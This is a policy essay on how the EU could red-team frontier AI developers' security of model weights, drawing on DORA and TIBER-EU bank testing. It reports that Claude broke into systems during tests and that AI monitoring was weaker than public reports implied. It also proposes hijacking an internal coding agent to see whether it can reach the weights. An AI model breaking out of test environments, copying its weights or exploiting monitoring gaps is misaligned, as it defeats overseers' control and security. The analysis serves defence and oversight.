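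Current intelligence on how states attack is harder to get. States may use software flaws that nobody has reported, tamper with equipment before it reaches a data centre, or recruit insiders. Security firms publish reports on past attacks, but the newest methods are usually secret, so testers who rely on these reports may test defences against older methods.

Even very skilled testers can't match a state's resources. RAND's OC4 attacker, the weaker of its two state-level classes, has about 100 people for a year, or 5,200 person-weeks. Ten testers working for 12 weeks have 120 person-weeks, about 2% of that. If they reach the weights, the developer almost certainly can't stop a state, but their failure would be much weaker evidence that the developer can.

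AI agents could narrow the gap, since GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the AI Security Institute's simulated company network within hours. But a developer may not want a competitor's model to map its network, because the map would pass through the competitor's servers. Testers could instead use an open-weight model on their own machines, or the developer's own model with its cyber safeguards off.

Finally, the testers need to keep their findings secret, because a thief could use a report on how they reached the weights to steal them.

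### How the candidates compare

| Candidate | Authority and access | Intelligence on states | Red-team skill | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office with contracted experts | Can demand access to the model and perhaps its servers; probably needs consent for the rest | Little of its own | Can hire it | Bound by confidentiality rules, but would hold files on several developers |
| ENISA | By invitation only | Partly depends on what member states share | More experience with exercises and guidance | Would need new arrangements for such sensitive findings |
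| National cybersecurity and intelligence services | NIS2 powers over some data centres and cloud companies; otherwise by invitation | The best available | Strong, at least in the larger countries | Used to handling secrets, but might exploit what they find |
| Private testers paid by the developer | Whatever the developer allows | Mostly commercial | Strong | Depends on the contract |
| Planned EU evaluation capacity | Probably by invitation | Not yet known | Not yet known | Not yet known |

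The AI Office has the strongest legal position, but developers may be reluctant to let its experts attack their networks because the test could give the office evidence for a fine. The office could make them more likely to consent by promising leniency for weaknesses that a company finds in a voluntary test and fixes quickly. This would not require a change in the law, because fines already depend on how serious an infringement is and how long it lasted.

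ENISA could help to find testers. It manages the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of private security firms that governments can call on after a serious attack. If governments don't need the firms for emergencies, they can use the services they have paid for to prepare for attacks. In July 2026 the European Commission urged them to do this, including through vulnerability scanning and automated penetration testing, in which software probes a system for ways in. A member state could perhaps use these services to test a data centre that hosts model weights. Automated scanning is much weaker than a test by skilled people with fresh intelligence, but it might find a forgotten server that those testers would otherwise start from.

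National services know the most about state attackers, though the knowledge is often in a different agency from the one that helps companies. In Germany, the BSI defends networks while the BND spies abroad. A developer would probably rather let in the BSI than the BND. The BSI could base an attack scenario on what the BND knows without telling the developer where the information came from.

Private testers are the easiest to arrange, but their client chooses what they may attack. A developer could exclude its staff or its oldest servers from the test and still get a genuine report from a respected firm. Signatories to the Code have a reason to do this, because the AI Office normally receives the report and a tough test could produce embarrassing findings. To prevent this, someone other than the developer would have to approve the scope.

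### Will the planned EU evaluation capacity test security?

The European Commission plans to launch a call for an organisation or group of organisations to evaluate AI models. *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives 2027 as the expected start. According to the plan, most of the leading bodies that test models before release are outside the EU, and some of this expertise should be inside it.

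The new body will evaluate what models can do and how effective providers' "mitigation measures" are. This could include the protection of model weights if "mitigation" is read broadly, as in the Code, which uses the word for security measures as well as for safety measures such as filters. The body is also supposed to support compliance with the Code, including Commitment 6 on security, and its work has to cover cybersecurity.

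The context suggests a narrower reading. The Commission introduces the cybersecurity requirement in a passage about evaluating AI models, which most naturally means testing how well they can hack. For outside evaluators, the plan cites the Code's Appendix 3.5, on model evaluations, rather than Appendix 4.5, on security reviews. It also says the evaluations happen before release, although a developer has to protect the weights from early in training.

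Weight security is therefore probably not part of the intended job, but the plan does not exclude it. The Commission could include it by requiring applicants, in the call, to have network red-team skills and staff with security clearances. Without that requirement, it may well choose a group that is excellent at testing models but has no experience of breaking into data centres.

The body's results will only be evidence that a provider can use and the AI Office can consider. It will not be a "conformity assessment body", which formally certifies that a product meets legal requirements. That limit is sensible for security testing, because a certificate would suggest far more certainty than a 12-week test can give. The body's lack of powers is a bigger problem. The Commission describes the body as "a European choice" for outside evaluations, so a provider could presumably choose a different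 evaluator.

### How the EU tests its banks

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires important financial institutions to undergo threat-led penetration testing. These tests imitate a particular kind of attacker and target the whole organisation, including its staff, whereas ordinary penetration tests look for technical weaknesses, often in a single system.

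The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the binding details. For practical guidance, authorities can use TIBER-EU ("threat intelligence-based ethical red teaming"), which the European Central Bank (ECB) first published in 2018. The current version is the *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025).

The authority picks the targets. For the largest banks in the euro area, the authority is the ECB, which considers a bank's importance to the financial system, the effect that a failure would have and the risks in its technology. The ECB updates its list of banks to test every year, according to its *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025). Each bank on the list names a single contact person, so that few people know a test is coming.

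The bank hires an outside threat intelligence provider, which studies who might attack the bank and how, and writes a report with realistic scenarios. A test manager appointed by the authority must approve this work before the testers base their simulated attack on it.

The bank usually hires another specialist firm as the red team, and DORA requires the largest banks to use outsiders. The team attacks the bank's live systems. It can use deceptive emails and phone calls, stolen passwords, and people who enter the building under a false identity. The active phase lasts at least 12 weeks. If the attackers get stuck, the bank can help them past an obstacle so they have time to test the next one.

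The bank's security staff, the "blue team", don't know about the test. Only a small control team inside the bank does, and it can stop the attack if something goes wrong. The ECB warns that live tests can crash systems and cause data to be lost or disclosed.

**How often.** Banks must undergo a test at least every three years, unless the authority changes the frequency.

**What the regulator sees.** The test manager follows the test from preparation to the end and can report a bank that breaks the rules, in which case the ECB can stop the test or require the bank to repeat it. After the test, DORA requires the bank to give the authority a summary of the relevant findings and a plan for fixing the weaknesses. The authority then issues an attestation that the bank carried out the test properly.

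Banks do not pass or fail the test. A bank whose defences collapsed on the first day can still get its attestation, which makes banks less likely to arrange an easy test. But a bank's regular supervisors are involved, so a bad result can still have consequences.

### What would carry over to an AI developer

Most of the TIBER-EU procedure would also work for AI developers. The framework is open to sectors other than finance, and an authority can use it for voluntary tests. Tests can include a bank's technology suppliers, so a test of an AI developer could include the cloud company that hosts its model. Not telling the blue team (the defenders) about the test would be especially valuable, because it would show whether anyone responds to the alerts that the Code requires.

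The red team should never take the real weights, because this would create an unprotected copy. The developer could instead place a harmless file of the same size beside the weights as a target, with the same encryption and access rules. If the testers get a readable copy of this file out of the building, they could probably have taken the model.

Three years between tests would be far too long. If the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about 200-fold in that time. Testing the defences with each new generation of model would make more sense, with smaller tests after major changes to the network.

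The scenarios would also need to include the developer's own models, because they count as possible insiders under the Code. Testers could take over an internal coding agent, give it hostile instructions and see whether it can reach the weights. TIBER-EU was designed to simulate human attackers, but its scenarios are flexible enough to include this.

The comparison is weakest on intelligence about attackers. A commercial provider can describe the criminals who rob banks, and it may know a fair amount about state groups from past attacks. It is less likely to know what a foreign intelligence service is planning against a frontier AI developer, so a national agency should at least review the test scenarios. TIBER-EU leaves room for this, since the ECB lists intelligence agencies among the authorities a country may consult when it adopts the framework.

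The other big difference is that a large European bank can't refuse a test and stay in good standing with its supervisor, while an AI developer can probably refuse one because DORA doesn't cover AI developers.

### What reading documents can miss

The AI Office could miss a lot if it avoided these difficulties by reading more of what developers write, as several reviews of Anthropic show. The reviews concern what Anthropic's models might do, not theft by outsiders, but some of the same monitoring would have to catch a model that tried to copy its own weights.

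In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models and gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, a fuller internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. They tended to agree, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

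The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have been too confident in the monitoring, even if every sentence in that version was true.

METR's October review was "relatively lightweight" and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review, but made no redactions. The AI Office similarly relies on the provider's written account when it reads a Model Report, but it can demand more documents.

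Hands-on work finds other problems. In a separate exercise, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking, with the company's permission, some of the internal systems Anthropic uses for security and for monitoring AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A foreign intelligence service would have more people and more time, though probably less access at the start.

A company can also be honestly mistaken about itself. A commentary on the same risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests. Because the company had not noticed the gap earlier, a regulator could not have learned of it from any document Anthropic wrote during those months.

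Outside review also helped Anthropic find a hacking incident it had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three break-ins. While gathering material for METR's review, Anthropic discovered records that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth break-in. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

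Documents may also contain very little about weight security. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long, and its "Model weight security" subsection fills less than one page. There are good reasons not to publish the details, and the report is not the Model Report that Anthropic must give the AI Office. But the public can't judge from it whether the company could stop a state attacker.

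Anthropic has since let METR see much more. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). The six also received company hardware and a place to work, and Anthropic can't veto the publication of their risk analysis.

More access led METR to a more critical answer on at least one question. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) used the internal report and extensive other private data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

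The public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. A report on a test of model-weight security would need even heavier redaction, so outsiders would have to trust the testers.

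Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues against trusting METR in this role. METR works in a research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, some of its people have close social ties to them, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges is right that the comparison fails on authority, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. The complaint about independence is less convincing so far, given how critical METR's October review was. But a developer that disliked such reviews could stop inviting them, whereas a public authority with legal powers wouldn't need an invitation.

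### How government-led testing could begin

The Commission's action plan doesn't include state-level tests of how developers guard their weights. Three existing ideas could be turned into such a programme.

The quickest option is a voluntary test modelled on those used in banking. Mistral is the obvious first candidate because it is based in Paris, where ANSSI could help write the scenarios and French officials could visit the premises. The company would hire the attackers, and the AI Office could observe. Mistral might welcome this if it sells to governments and banks that worry about security. However, the companies with the worst security are the least likely to volunteer.

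The Commission could also get a test through its enforcement powers. To settle a case, a company could offer a binding commitment to undergo a threat-led test within six months, with a scope that the AI Office approves. Because the company would have agreed to the test, even if under pressure, nobody would have to argue about whether Article 92 covers a simulated attack.

Amodei's proposal goes further in one respect, because he wants every frontier company to give embedded outside evaluators continuing access. Anthropic has started doing this unilaterally. Evaluators who stay can notice if someone switches off a safeguard after a one-time test would have ended. If the EU adopted this idea, it would need to choose the evaluators itself and give them a legal right to stay. It would also still need a red team, because evaluators who know the staff and use company laptops are badly placed to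 imitate a foreign spy.

A lasting programme would need a law. The simplest version would copy DORA's testing duty into the AI Act for models with systemic risk and let the AI Office choose the companies and approve the scope of their tests. The law would also have to specify which national agencies contribute intelligence, which would probably be the hardest part to negotiate because member states guard their control over national security.

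### Would it work if most weights are outside the EU?

The most practical objection is that a European test might cover a few servers near Frankfurt while the main copies of the model are in Texas. The European Commission itself notes that frontier AI is mainly developed outside the EU.

However, the copy near Frankfurt is worth testing for its own sake, and Europeans can test much of the rest remotely. If the company agrees, a red team in Paris can send a deceptive email to an engineer in San Francisco as easily as a foreign spy can. Europeans need American cooperation to test physical security, such as whether someone could walk into the Texas data centre with a false badge.

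### Would the testers make theft easier?

They could. A foreign service that can't get into a developer's network might try the red team's laptops or the AI Office's files instead.

The banking rules partly solve this, because they give the authority a summary of the findings rather than every technical detail. The full report could stay on an isolated computer at the developer, where cleared officials could read it. The developer could also fix the worst weaknesses before sending anything to Brussels, which would make the file much less useful to a thief. Some risk would remain, but without testing, a state may find the network's weaknesses before the developer does.

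### Could the US government block it?

The US government might well try to block such testing. In June the Commerce Department issued an order on foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced model, and letting a European team probe the defences around such a model would seem at least as sensitive. Any American agencies that help to protect the weights wouldn't want to reveal how they do it.

The US and the EU both want to keep the weights from Chinese and Russian intelligence. American agencies could run the test themselves and let a few cleared Europeans observe, or confirm to the AI Office that a company had undergone a test and fixed the weaknesses found. The AI Office would then be relying on another government's word, which is better than the developer's alone but isn't independent verification. If Washington refused even this, Europe could test only the copies and staff on its own territory,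 and that part of the objection has no good answer.

### Would agencies keep the flaws they find?

An intelligence service that discovers an unknown flaw in widely used software can tell the maker, who will fix it for everyone, or keep quiet and use the flaw to spy. A developer that lets such a service into its network may therefore be left with a flaw that the service knows about but hasn't disclosed. An American company might also fear that a European service wants the company's model for itself or for a European competitor.

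The best protection is to have the agency describe how a hostile state might attack and have private testers carry out the attack, under a contract that requires them to report every flaw to the developer. The agency would never enter the network, and the decoy file would prevent anyone from obtaining the real weights. NIS2 already requires member states to have policies for disclosing vulnerabilities, and the European Commission has asked them to update these policies for flaws that attackers exploit with AI.

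But this arrangement can't make an agency share its best knowledge. If an agency uses a method itself, it will probably leave that method out of the scenario, and the developer may never learn that it is vulnerable to it. The test would then cover what European agencies are willing to reveal about state attackers. That is likely to be more than a commercial provider knows, but less than the most capable states can do.
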